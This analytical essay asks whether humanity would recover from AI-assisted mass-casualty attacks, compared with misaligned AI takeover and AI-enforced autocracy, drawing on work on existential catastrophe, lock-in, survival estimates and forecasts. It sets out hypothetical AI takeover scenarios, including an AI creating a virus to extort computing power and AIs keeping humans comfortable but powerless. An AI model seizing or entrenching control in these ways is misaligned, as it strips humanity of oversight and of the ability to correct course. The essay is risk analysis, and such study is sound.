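# Can civilization recover? AI misuse catastrophes compared with AI takeover and entrenched autocracy

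## The claim and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a global disaster in several ways. People could use it to kill on a vast scale, for example with a pathogen that an AI system helped them design. AI systems could take control in pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Or a ruler could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI, and so no longer need other people's cooperation to stay in power. Many of the people who compare these dangers think humanity would most likely recover from the mass killing. Survivors could have children, relearn lost skills and in time build a decent society again, whereas an AI takeover or an automated dictatorship might never end.

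The asymmetry claim is that misuse catastrophes are usually recoverable, while misaligned takeover and AI-enforced autocracy may be permanent. These terms need definitions because "misuse" in ordinary speech covers both a terrorist's use of AI and a dictator's. A *misuse catastrophe* is mass death or destruction that people deliberately cause with the help of AI, without gaining lasting rule as a result. In a *misaligned takeover*, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control over humanity's future. *AI-enforced autocracy* is rule by one person or a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters to stay in power.

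How people rank these dangers affects what they do about them, because a remedy for one can worsen another. Restricting the strongest models to governments and a few trusted companies hinders terrorists but also concentrates power. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay of July 2026, sorts bad outcomes along similar lines and opposes restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few". It adds a category for outcomes that fit nowhere else, a "hot mess" of many failures with no single cause, and its author guesses that a bad future would most likely fall there. The three kinds of event can also overlap. The essay recounts a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which an AI creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. By the definitions above, this is a misaligned takeover because no human chose the deaths, but at first it would look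 like an attack.

### The five premises

The asymmetry claim, together with the ranking that people draw from it, rests on five premises.

1. Most misuse catastrophes would leave enough survivors.
2. The survivors would rebuild technology and open institutions.
3. A misaligned AI that took over would be able to stay in control, and motivated to.
4. AI would remove the ways in which autocracies have ended.
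5. Permanent losses deserve extra weight.

"Enough" in premise 1 means at least a minimum viable population, the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. The word "most" means that a single weapon that could kill everyone would not refute the premise. Such a weapon would still seriously weaken the claim if it accounted for a large share of the danger.

Premise 2 covers both technology and open institutions. These are separate achievements, and proof that survivors could relearn metallurgy would be weak evidence that they would end up with courts and elections. Premise 3 also has two parts, since an AI would need both the power to rule forever and the wish to do so, and it might have only one of them.

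Premise 4 is that AI would close, entirely or almost entirely, the routes by which autocracies have ended or loosened in the past. These include defeat in war, a contested succession, a coup, a revolt and reform from above. Premise 5 is a moral judgment. Someone could accept the other four premises and still hold that a billion deaths this century are worse than a tyranny in the year 50,000.

A person can reject one premise without giving up the whole claim. Someone who thinks dictators will always have rivals, even with AI, can drop premise 4 and keep the comparison between misuse and misaligned takeover. Doubts about premise 2 weaken the claim more, because they affect the recoverable side of every comparison.

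Two further points usually go unstated. The first is how likely each event is, which none of the five premises covers. A recoverable disaster that is ten times as likely may still deserve more of the effort. The second is that whatever lasts must also be bad. An AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that calling this a long-term loss requires judging that the AI civilization would be worse than a human one. Most readers will make that judgement, but premise 3 alone does not establish it.

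### Existential catastrophe

The terms this debate uses for permanent loss come largely from the philosopher Toby Ord. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This can happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse that leaves a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value".

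A misuse catastrophe threatens the first two of these, extinction and unrecoverable collapse. AI-enforced autocracy threatens dystopia, and a misaligned takeover could end in either dystopia or extinction. In Ord's terms, the asymmetry claim is that mass killing seldom leads to extinction or unrecoverable collapse, whereas entrenched rule is unrecoverable by its nature. Collapse alone is a weaker condition than unrecoverable collapse. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez uses "civilizational collapse" to mean that nearly all of the world's critical systems (government, industrial food, water, power) fail together for more than six months, and a society could recover from that within a century. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave a worse example, a catastrophe that ruins the environment as well as bringing down civilization.

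"Potential" is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible. Almost nothing could destroy potential in that sense, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back. Her more useful example is a global dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of about 1% that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible under that dictatorship, but the takeover surely counts as a catastrophe.

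Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(given C) > α × [E(before) − E(given immediate, painless extinction)]

where α is some large fraction. She suggests 90% but allows that 50% would be reasonable. To see how this works, put extinction at 0 and the expected future before the takeover at 100. Suppose that life under the dictatorship is worth nothing on this scale and that an escape would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of escape the takeover leaves an expected value of 1. The loss of 99 passes either threshold. With a 60% chance of escape the loss is 40, and the takeover passes neither, however cruel it may be for the people living through it.

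On this approach, the definition does not require permanence. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people, after which the world returns to normal. If the number is high enough, the loss equals that of extinction, even though the episode ends within two centuries. She regards the case as unrealistic and thinks one might add a condition of permanence to keep attention on the cases people really worry about. Adding it would be a choice of focus and would not by itself establish premise 5.

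### Three levels of recovery

"Recovery" can mean the return of population, of industrial technology, or of a society free to correct its course. Much of the disagreement about the asymmetry claim arises because people mean different things by the word.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw nearly the same distinctions. They count a catastrophe as non-existential if humans survive, enough of civilization's capacity remains or can be restored, and people keep or can regain meaningful agency. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. They add that a recovered civilization need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. This is sensible, because a society can be free to correct its course without resembling a present-day democracy, provided that its members can notice mistakes, argue about them and reverse them.

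The levels matter most when we compare different kinds of event. A fair comparison of a pandemic and an autocracy uses the third level for both, which is how likely the descendants of the pandemic's survivors or the autocrat's subjects are to live in a society that can correct itself. If we instead judge the pandemic on population and industry, where the prospects look fairly good, and the autocracy on freedom, where they look terrible, the difference in standards creates an asymmetry. An autocracy with full cities and working power stations has lost nothing at the levels where the pandemic did its damage. Evidence about genetic diversity or surviving machine tools therefore answers only part of the question.

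### What counts as lock-in

The other half of the claim depends on what "permanent" means. The usual term for permanence is lock-in, which Ord says happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject this wording in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of what artificial general intelligence would make feasible. (AGI here means AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) They object that "impossible" leaves open who is unable to make the change. Suppose people build an AI to enforce a constitution forever, and design it not to want to stop. In one sense, the AI could still stop tomorrow. Whether the constitution is "almost impossible to change" therefore depends on whether we count the AI among those who might change it, and on what options we think it has.

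Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by the range of likely outcomes instead. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours. The observer still treats the weather and the exact genes of future people as random, but knows how such regimes tend to go.

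By this standard, extinction is a lock-in event. So is the moment when independent groups of settlers leave for space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. Lock-in need not be bad, since basic human rights could also become locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not separate a rash ruler who freezes today's opinions from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. They argue mainly that lasting institutions would be feasible, and discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to build them.

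MacAskill calls their definition of "lock-in" the best available but finds the term awkward because it suggests a state with no way out. In some of the cases that matter most, people in power keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely even though they could change their views and alter it, and "it's just that they won't". MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. MacAskill admits that there is no sharp line between this and ordinary historical influence, but the approach does allow for estimates. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

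Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a global lock-in of values may eventually end, so long as it lasts at least millions of years. This is a very demanding standard of permanence. A regime with only a 1% chance of falling in any given century has an even chance of falling within about 6,900 years, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. To make autocracy permanent, AI would have to push the chance of a fall toward zero and keep it there; making falls rare would not be enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also observe that, by the same arithmetic, societies with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should be expected to end up in one, given enough time.

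### Four test cases

Four invented cases show where the definitions part company.

| Case | Level of recovery still missing | Almost impossible to change? | Few outcomes still likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people die; industry returns after 3,000 years, under harsh empires | Freedom to correct course | Probably not | Only if the empires have narrowed the long run |
| An autocracy liberalizes after 300 years | None, in the end | No, as it turned out | Depends on the odds at the start |
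| AI rulers keep people comfortable but powerless | Freedom to correct course | Yes for the people, perhaps not for the AI rulers | Yes, if the AI rulers' goals are stable |
| A dictator could relent and never does | Freedom to correct course | No, since one person could change it | Yes, if relenting was always unlikely |

Defenders of the asymmetry claim have the die-off in mind when they call a misuse catastrophe recoverable, and by most definitions they are right. Three thousand years is 0.3% of a million. Rival empires rise and fall, and a well-informed observer might find the long run about as open as before the attack. Yet more than a hundred generations would have lived and died in the meantime, and society would still not have reached the third level of recovery. A society that regains industry could also go on to build AI, and in this case it would do so under an emperor. The misuse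 catastrophe would then have led to an AI-enforced autocracy thousands of years later.

By comparison, the autocracy that liberalizes after 300 years looks like the milder disaster. It ends in a tenth of the time, and people don't have to reinvent technology such as the steam engine. It is still hardly a U-turn, the term for an episode in which a move toward autocracy is closely followed by a move back toward democracy. But it shows that some autocracies are more recoverable than some massacres, so the asymmetry claim can only be about what usually happens.

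Whether a takeover that later gave way to liberalization was an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. If we judge by how things turned out, it wasn't one, though Greaves points out that on this definition nobody could be sure, just after a takeover, whether a catastrophe had occurred. If we judge by the odds at the time, it may have been one, provided liberalization was unlikely. Greaves would then describe the sequence as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential *eucatastrophe*, an event that raises expected value as sharply as the takeover lowered it.

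The comfortable but powerless people have a large population and plenty of industry. If they have no realistic way to regain meaningful influence, Sienicki and Sienicki class their situation as permanent disempowerment, one of three extreme endpoints alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They stress that it can happen gradually, through delegation, without any disaster. Ord's wording fits less well, because a comfortable world is not obviously one "with little or no value". In Greaves's terms, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on α and on how much the people could have achieved if left to themselves. A future that keeps 30% of its expected value has lost 70%, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* takes the blunter view that a future controlled by AI, or by a small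 group of unelected humans, is not a good one even if everybody is materially well off. Anyone who disagrees has a reason to worry less about misaligned takeover, at least the kind that leaves people well off.

MacAskill wanted a new term for cases like that of a dictator who never relents. Taken literally, "almost impossible to change" does not describe this case, because the dictator could change everything at any time, even if a well-informed observer would predict that this will never happen. MacAskill accepts that a global dictatorship leaves the range of futures open in principle, because the dictator might cede power or think hard about values. But moral progress often depends on having to justify oneself to critics, and a dictator does not have to do this.

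In its two-hundredth year, this dictatorship may look just like the one that will liberalize a century later. Appearances can also give false hope. Greaves describes a "secret lock-in", in which only the inner circle knows that AI has made the regime permanent, while a resistance movement keeps hoping, rationally given its evidence. So the early record of an AI-enforced autocracy would be poor evidence of whether it could end. Better evidence would have to come from the mechanisms that keep the regime in place.

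### Who relies on the claim

Three texts often seem to stand behind the asymmetry claim. None of them contains all of it.

The closest is AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, part of an online introduction to AI safety. According to the article, pandemics, environmental disasters and even nuclear wars could kill billions but "would probably leave part of human civilization alive to recover", and future generations could still flourish. An AI takeover is different because the AI would keep shaping the world for its own ends rather than strike once. This covers premises 1 to 3, but only briefly. The article applies a single "probably" to both survival and rebuilding and does not distinguish the three levels of recovery. It describes permanence as an "inherent feature" of an AI seizing control for its own long-term purposes. That description includes a motive for staying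 in charge but leaves open the factual question of whether the AI could do so. The article does support the assumption that an AI's rule would be bad, on the grounds that joy and consciousness are unlikely to be useful to the AI's projects. Its examples of recoverable catastrophes do not include deliberate attacks made with AI, and its comparison leaves out AI-enforced autocracy.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Askell and colleagues write that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". They treat reversibility as part of how severe a harm is, and they ask Claude to give proper weight to the difference between unrecoverable situations and those that are "bad but recoverable".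 This is premise 5 or something close to it. They also state part of premise 4, that power grabs have always needed many people to cooperate and AI could make those people unnecessary. They place global takeover, whether by AIs or by a group of humans (including Anthropic's own staff), among the outcomes they would consider most catastrophic.

Askell and colleagues do not, however, support this with any estimate of how the survivors of an attack would fare. Their absolute prohibitions include both helping to make mass-casualty weapons and helping a group to seize illegitimate, absolute control, without ranking them. It would be fair to cite them for the view that irreversibility makes a harm worse, but not for the view that mass killing is usually reversible.

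*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes nearer to ranking the dangers. Amodei separates "misuse for destruction" from "misuse for seizing power", which matches the division between misuse catastrophe and AI-enforced autocracy, and thinks we should worry about the seizure of power "likely substantially more". Part of the argument is that an autocracy that ran on AI would be extremely hard to reform or overthrow. Autocracies today depend on people to carry out orders, and there are often limits to what people will do, but one that ran on AI would have no such limits. Amodei does not justify the ranking by arguing that societies recover from mass death. The essay also contains a counterexample to any blanket version of premise 1. Mirror life, organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in all known life,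 might resist every natural process that breaks down living matter, and in the worst case could destroy all life on Earth. Amodei calls such risks obscure but wants people to treat them as first-class risks.

Amodei also raises a possibility that the five premises leave out. AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, and an overreaction to that danger could lead toward an autocratic surveillance state. An attack that humanity's population and industry could easily survive might therefore help bring about the kind of rule that humanity could not get rid of.

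## Whether enough people would survive a mass-casualty attack

Premise 1 holds that most misuse catastrophes would leave enough people alive to repopulate the Earth. Hardly anyone has studied this at length. Luisa Rodriguez, whose definition of civilizational collapse appeared above, may have spent the most time on it, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

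The main study is Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). "Directly" means within about a generation. Rodriguez leaves aside how likely such catastrophes are, and whether the survivors might stagnate or end up in a dystopia. She examined what could kill off the survivors of three hypothetical catastrophes, each defined by the damage it does, considering threats such as hunger, radiation, violence and isolation. She read papers and popular books, interviewed experts and made many rough calculations. By her own log, she spent between 13 and 23 hours on the questions she lists, only about three of them on the extra problems of the worst catastrophe. She calls the result a first step, "not a final or decisive one".

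### How few people would be enough

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. Eight hundred people would be 0.00001% of those alive today. Even a smaller group would not necessarily die out, though it would have more problems from harmful recessive genes. Her example is the Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million people descended from roughly 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of Tay-Sachs, cystic fibrosis and some cancers, but their population still grew fast. She therefore treats her extinction estimates as upper bounds. The example only addresses genetics, though, since the 350 founders lived among a far larger population and did not have to sustain an economy on their own.

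Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not well before numbers fall that low, somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors (99.999% and 99.9999% dead), even if the climate and infrastructure are unharmed. With so few people left, failed harvests, droughts and storms could wipe out the remaining groups while they still had plenty of genetic diversity.

### Three catastrophes

| Dead at once | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's verdict on extinction | Probability she attached to it |
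|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely | 10–30% |

The last column comes from *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022). It helps because "fairly unlikely" sounds safer than it is. Grilo's central value for the worst case is 17%, or about one in six.

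The case in which 50% of people die is the closest to an attack with an engineered pathogen, since a disease leaves roads and power lines intact. Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, and most of the experts she spoke to agreed, although a few expected collapse at this death toll or a lower one. If it did collapse, she expects people to fight over what was left in shops and warehouses until only 10 to 100 million remained, which means the aftermath would kill nearly as many people as the disease. Once the supplies ran out, up to 10 million could live by hunting and gathering, or hundreds of millions by advanced subsistence farming. All of these populations are several orders of magnitude above the minimum viable population.

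A long comment on the study argues that even this is far too gloomy. Half as many people would need half as much food, and they could keep the best half of the farmland, oil wells and power plants. The comment adds that agriculture makes up closer to 5% than 10% of the world economy, and much of that goes on meat and other luxuries, so there would be spare workers to retrain. Another commenter replied that in a pandemic heading toward 50% deaths, many workers in critical industries would stay at home, and the army could not feasibly replace them. The reply seems more accurate for an attack in progress, but Rodriguez's case starts after the deaths have stopped, when workers would no longer have that reason to stay at home.

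In the 90% case, a nuclear war causes a nuclear winter. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5–10°C in the Southern. Almost nobody in the north could farm by normal methods, but farming might continue in New Zealand and Australia, and possibly in South America and Central Africa. She expects the population to drop to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions, and the cold to last ten years at most.

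She makes a similar argument about radiation. Researchers in the 1980s estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that megatonnage, so she scales the figure down to 7.5%, though she notes that billions could still live in that area. Nuclear reactors might also melt down if nobody tended them. But Australia has only one reactor and covers nearly 3 million square miles, while the Chernobyl accident contaminated under 60,000.

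If 99.99% of people died, the new danger would be that survivors live too far apart. If the 800,000 survivors lived in evenly spaced bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Bands of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks they would find each other within a generation, because people would head for the same rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and because petrol keeps for about five years and diesel for ten. Her estimate ignores mountains and oceans and assumes that people want to meet, though after a plague they might well avoid each other. She names deliberate avoidance as one of her two main uncertainties. The other is whether she has underestimated how often and how badly droughts, storms and disease would strike.

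### Leftover supplies and missing skills

All three verdicts depend on a "grace period", Rodriguez's term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* for the time survivors can live on leftover supplies while learning to do without them. Its length depends on how many people share those supplies. By the study's estimates, they would last several months to a year for a population in the billions, and up to a decade or more for hundreds of millions. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest goods would last 50 years if nothing spoiled, so spoilage would set the limit. A deadlier catastrophe therefore gives survivors more time but leaves fewer people who know how things work.

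These numbers are uncertain. Rodriguez says her sources for them were particularly poor, and she assumes that people would eat the food in order of perishability. A year later, she gave Wiblin and Harris much lower estimates for a world with half its people dead, under a week for supermarket food and a week or two for grain. But she left out livestock, which would raise the totals. According to the comment that disputes her 50% case, the world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats amount to hundreds of billions of person-days of food, enough to feed four billion people for a couple of months or more.

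Time to learn helps only if people can learn fast enough, and the best evidence that they might not is in the study itself. Rodriguez recounts several cases from Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* in which fit, well-equipped explorers died in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did, for example by finding the holes in the ice where seals come up to breathe. Burke and Wills died in Australia among people who knew how to prepare nardoo, a desert plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless the cook follows several steps that no newcomer would guess.

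Rodriguez answers that modern survivors would have books. She checked the *SAS Survival Handbook* for the facts that would have saved the explorers and found nearly all of them. This is a weak test because she already knew what to look for. Her better answer is that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Even if only a tenth of those who survived the 50% case kept their land and seed, that would leave more than 50 million people who already know how to feed themselves.

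Violence could cut the grace period short. Sociologists who study disasters find that people mostly cooperate after them, and Rodriguez gave Wiblin and Harris the example of Hiroshima, where trains were running again by about the second day. But those survivors could expect outside help. In the study, Rodriguez thinks survivors without that hope would almost certainly fight, and that the fighting would die down once there were enough supplies for those who remained. A commenter objected that people also fight for revenge, for power and out of fear that the other side will strike first. Some groups might also regain the use of nuclear or biological weapons before anyone had restored treaties or police. Rodriguez spent only an hour or two on this question for each of the two cases where she discusses it, and it is probably the least developed part of the study. Her strongest point is that it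 would be hard for a war between scattered groups to reach all of them.

### The arithmetic of separate groups

Rodriguez turns that point into a toy calculation. Suppose that *n* groups survive the catastrophe, that each has a probability *q* of dying out, and that the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of another. Humanity dies out only if every group does, so

P(extinction) = qⁿ

Now take a very pessimistic *q* of 99% and divide 8 million survivors (99.9% dead) in different ways.

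| Groups | People in each | 0.99ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | Practically zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% |

A group of a million people is much less likely to die out than a group of a thousand. Large groups look more dangerous in the table because it holds *q*, the chance that a given group dies out, fixed across group sizes. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too high for any large group. For the 99.99% case, she would set *q* at no more than 90% for groups of 10,000. At 90%, the chance that all 80 such groups die out is about 1 in 5,000. For groups of 100,000, her upper limit is 80%, which gives a 17% chance that all 8 groups die out.

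The formula's result depends on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez acknowledges this and gives reasons for and against the assumption. Distance protects groups from each other's floods and epidemics, and some groups will happen to have farmers or natural immunity. But a nuclear winter cools the whole planet, and all the survivors might share the same shock and distrust. She concludes that the assumption is fairly sound when the survivors are few and scattered.

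Even distant groups' chances of survival are also correlated, because nobody knows *q*, and whatever makes it higher than expected probably does so everywhere. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *q* is 99% and a 10% chance that the world is harsher than anyone thought and *q* is 99.99% for every group. With 800 groups, the probability of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 11, and nearly all of that risk comes from the harsher scenario. Rodriguez seems to allow for something like this. For the case in which 90% of people die, she puts the probability of extinction at 1–10%, while her formula gives practically zero for most ways of dividing the 800 million survivors into groups. The calculation is good evidence that local misfortunes would not add up to extinction, but it assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which would be false if an attack reached every group at once.

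### Past die-offs and bottlenecks

No die-off in history has killed 90% of the world's population, but some regional ones have been large. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and epidemics after European contact killed up to 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. According to the comment that disputes Rodriguez's 50% case, food production per head did not break down among the survivors in either case. By comparison, natural disasters killed over 3.5 million people, just under 0.2% of humanity, in 1931, their deadliest year of the past century.

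Recent evidence makes it unlikely that the Toba supervolcano, which erupted about 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, as some researchers once thought. Even a near miss would be ambiguous evidence, because humans could have survived through resilience or luck, and nobody would be here to study the event if they had died out. The length of time humans have survived is more useful, because it helps estimate the yearly risk of extinction. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for somewhere between 100,000 and a million years, so their yearly chance of natural extinction must have been low.

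None of this can show how a modern society would cope. Medieval villagers grew their own food and could continue to do so after half the village had died, but most people in a present-day city depend on power, fuel and freight supplied by strangers. In the Americas, colonists also kept arriving from societies that these epidemics had not depopulated, so the survivors were not on their own.

Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. Some companies could shift spare power between cities, which is efficient, and these companies could also choose how much spare capacity to keep. In simulations, the companies with linked cities were 35 times more likely to lose power in all ten at once. Modern economies have similar links in banking, hospitals and manufacturing. However, the experiment is about the collapse of systems,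 while premise 1 is about whether enough people would survive. A world could lose every power grid and still have thousands of times the minimum viable population.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

Few forecasts estimate the chances of a mass-casualty event and of extinction separately. The best known come from a 2022 tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. That threshold is below Rodriguez's turning point but above the minimum viable population, so humanity might recover in a few of the cases counted as extinction.

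The pathogen figures below come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the all-cause totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. All are medians for the period to 2100. The last column is the ratio of the two medians, so it only roughly indicates what individual forecasters thought.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
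|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1 in 85 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 1 in 3 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 1 in 9 |
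| Any cause | Domain experts | 20% | 6% | 1 in 3 |

The superforecasters' estimates fit the asymmetry claim well, at least for extinction. They imply that a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen would leave survivors 79 times out of 80, and one from AI only five times out of six. The biorisk experts' estimates do not fit the claim, because they imply that an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have a one in three chance of killing practically everyone. That is no better than the chance the AI experts' estimates imply for an AI catastrophe.

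It is hard to know which group to believe. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. The organisers also asked for no written reasons on these questions, for fear of giving attackers ideas, so nobody can check the arguments. The two groups still disagreed after four months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found them about equally accurate. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages.

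Newer forecasts cover only catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The events in premise 1 may therefore have become more likely, but the forecast is not evidence of how many people would survive them.

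Grilo tried to connect the two by combining forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus with Rodriguez's judgements, and estimated a 0.22% chance of extinction from synthetic biology this century. Nearly all of that risk comes from events that kill more than 95% of people, which Grilo gives a 25% chance of ending in extinction. That 25% looks much too high on Grilo's own assumptions. If every death toll between 95% and 100% is equally likely, only one such event in 500 leaves fewer than 800,000 survivors, and even with 800,000 survivors, Grilo puts the chance of extinction at about 0.2% if infrastructure is intact. The 25% should then be well under 1%, and the chance of extinction from synthetic biology under 0.01%, close to the superforecasters' figure. Treating all those death tolls as equally likely may be reasonable for an accident, but it is harder to justify for a deliberate attack,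 because someone who releases a pathogen to kill everyone is aiming for 100%.

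## Whether survivors would rebuild

Population could recover fairly quickly, even after an extreme die-off. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2.2% a year, and at that rate it multiplies by ten roughly every century. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez also considered slower growth of 1% a year, as in early farming societies. At that rate, if a catastrophe killed 99.999% of people, the survivors' descendants would match today's population in about 1,200 years.

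Premise 2 is that the survivors would also rebuild technology and open institutions. The most detailed attempt to test the claim about technology is a rough draft that Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020 under Lewis Dartnell's supervision. She released it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She deliberately starts from a bad case, in which the survivors' descendants have lost both farming and industry.

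### A revolution that happened once

People in several separate regions took up farming within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez infers that farming would return quickly in any suitable climate. Industry is harder to judge. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) counts only one "pristine" industrial revolution, and has so far found no plausible alternative that doesn't just move the same technologies elsewhere.

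The industrial revolution started independently only once, but this tells us little about how hard it is to industrialize. By the eighteenth century, ideas and goods travelled so widely that the first industrial revolution would probably have spread before a second could start independently, even if industrializing were easy. Some economic historians think Rome and Song China came close to industrializing. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery before its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Others argue that Britain needed cheap energy, high wages and a culture of invention together, and that this combination may be very rare.

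Rodriguez puts numbers on this by assuming that industry has the same chance of appearing in every year after farming begins. Her best guess for the average wait is 10,000 years, so

P(industry within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/10,000)

This gives a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. In her pessimistic version, Britain was lucky, and only one in ten re-run histories would have industrialized as early as ours did. The average wait is then 90,000 years.

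Survivors would differ from the first farmers in several ways, and she estimates how much each difference would speed up or slow down their progress.

| What would be different | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Books and remembered knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth, through better hygiene and medicine | 1.1–3 times |
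| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5–10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3–90 times |

She divides the average waits by 3 to 90 to get her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and her pessimistic guess of 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the acceleration comes from the row for institutions, which she calls very speculative. Without that row, the divisor is only 0.5 to 9, and the best guess rises to between about 1,100 and 18,000 years. Her optimism about industry therefore depends on assuming much of what the other half of premise 2 has to establish.

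She then asks whether humanity would last that long. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, which gives a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering technological civilization. A more cautious bound of 1 in 14,000 a year, based on *Homo sapiens* alone, lowers the chance in her pessimistic case to between 32% and 93%.

All these figures assume that people will industrialize eventually unless something kills them first. They leave out permanent obstacles and ones that last hundreds of thousands of years. Rodriguez later became less optimistic mainly because of such obstacles. She thinks extreme global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels.

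### Tools, books and lost skills

MacAskill also expects survivors to re-industrialize. According to A Happier World, a video series that summarizes the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. But the survivors would have machines to take apart, libraries to consult and probably a few engineers and chemists. Getting back to today's level could still take centuries.

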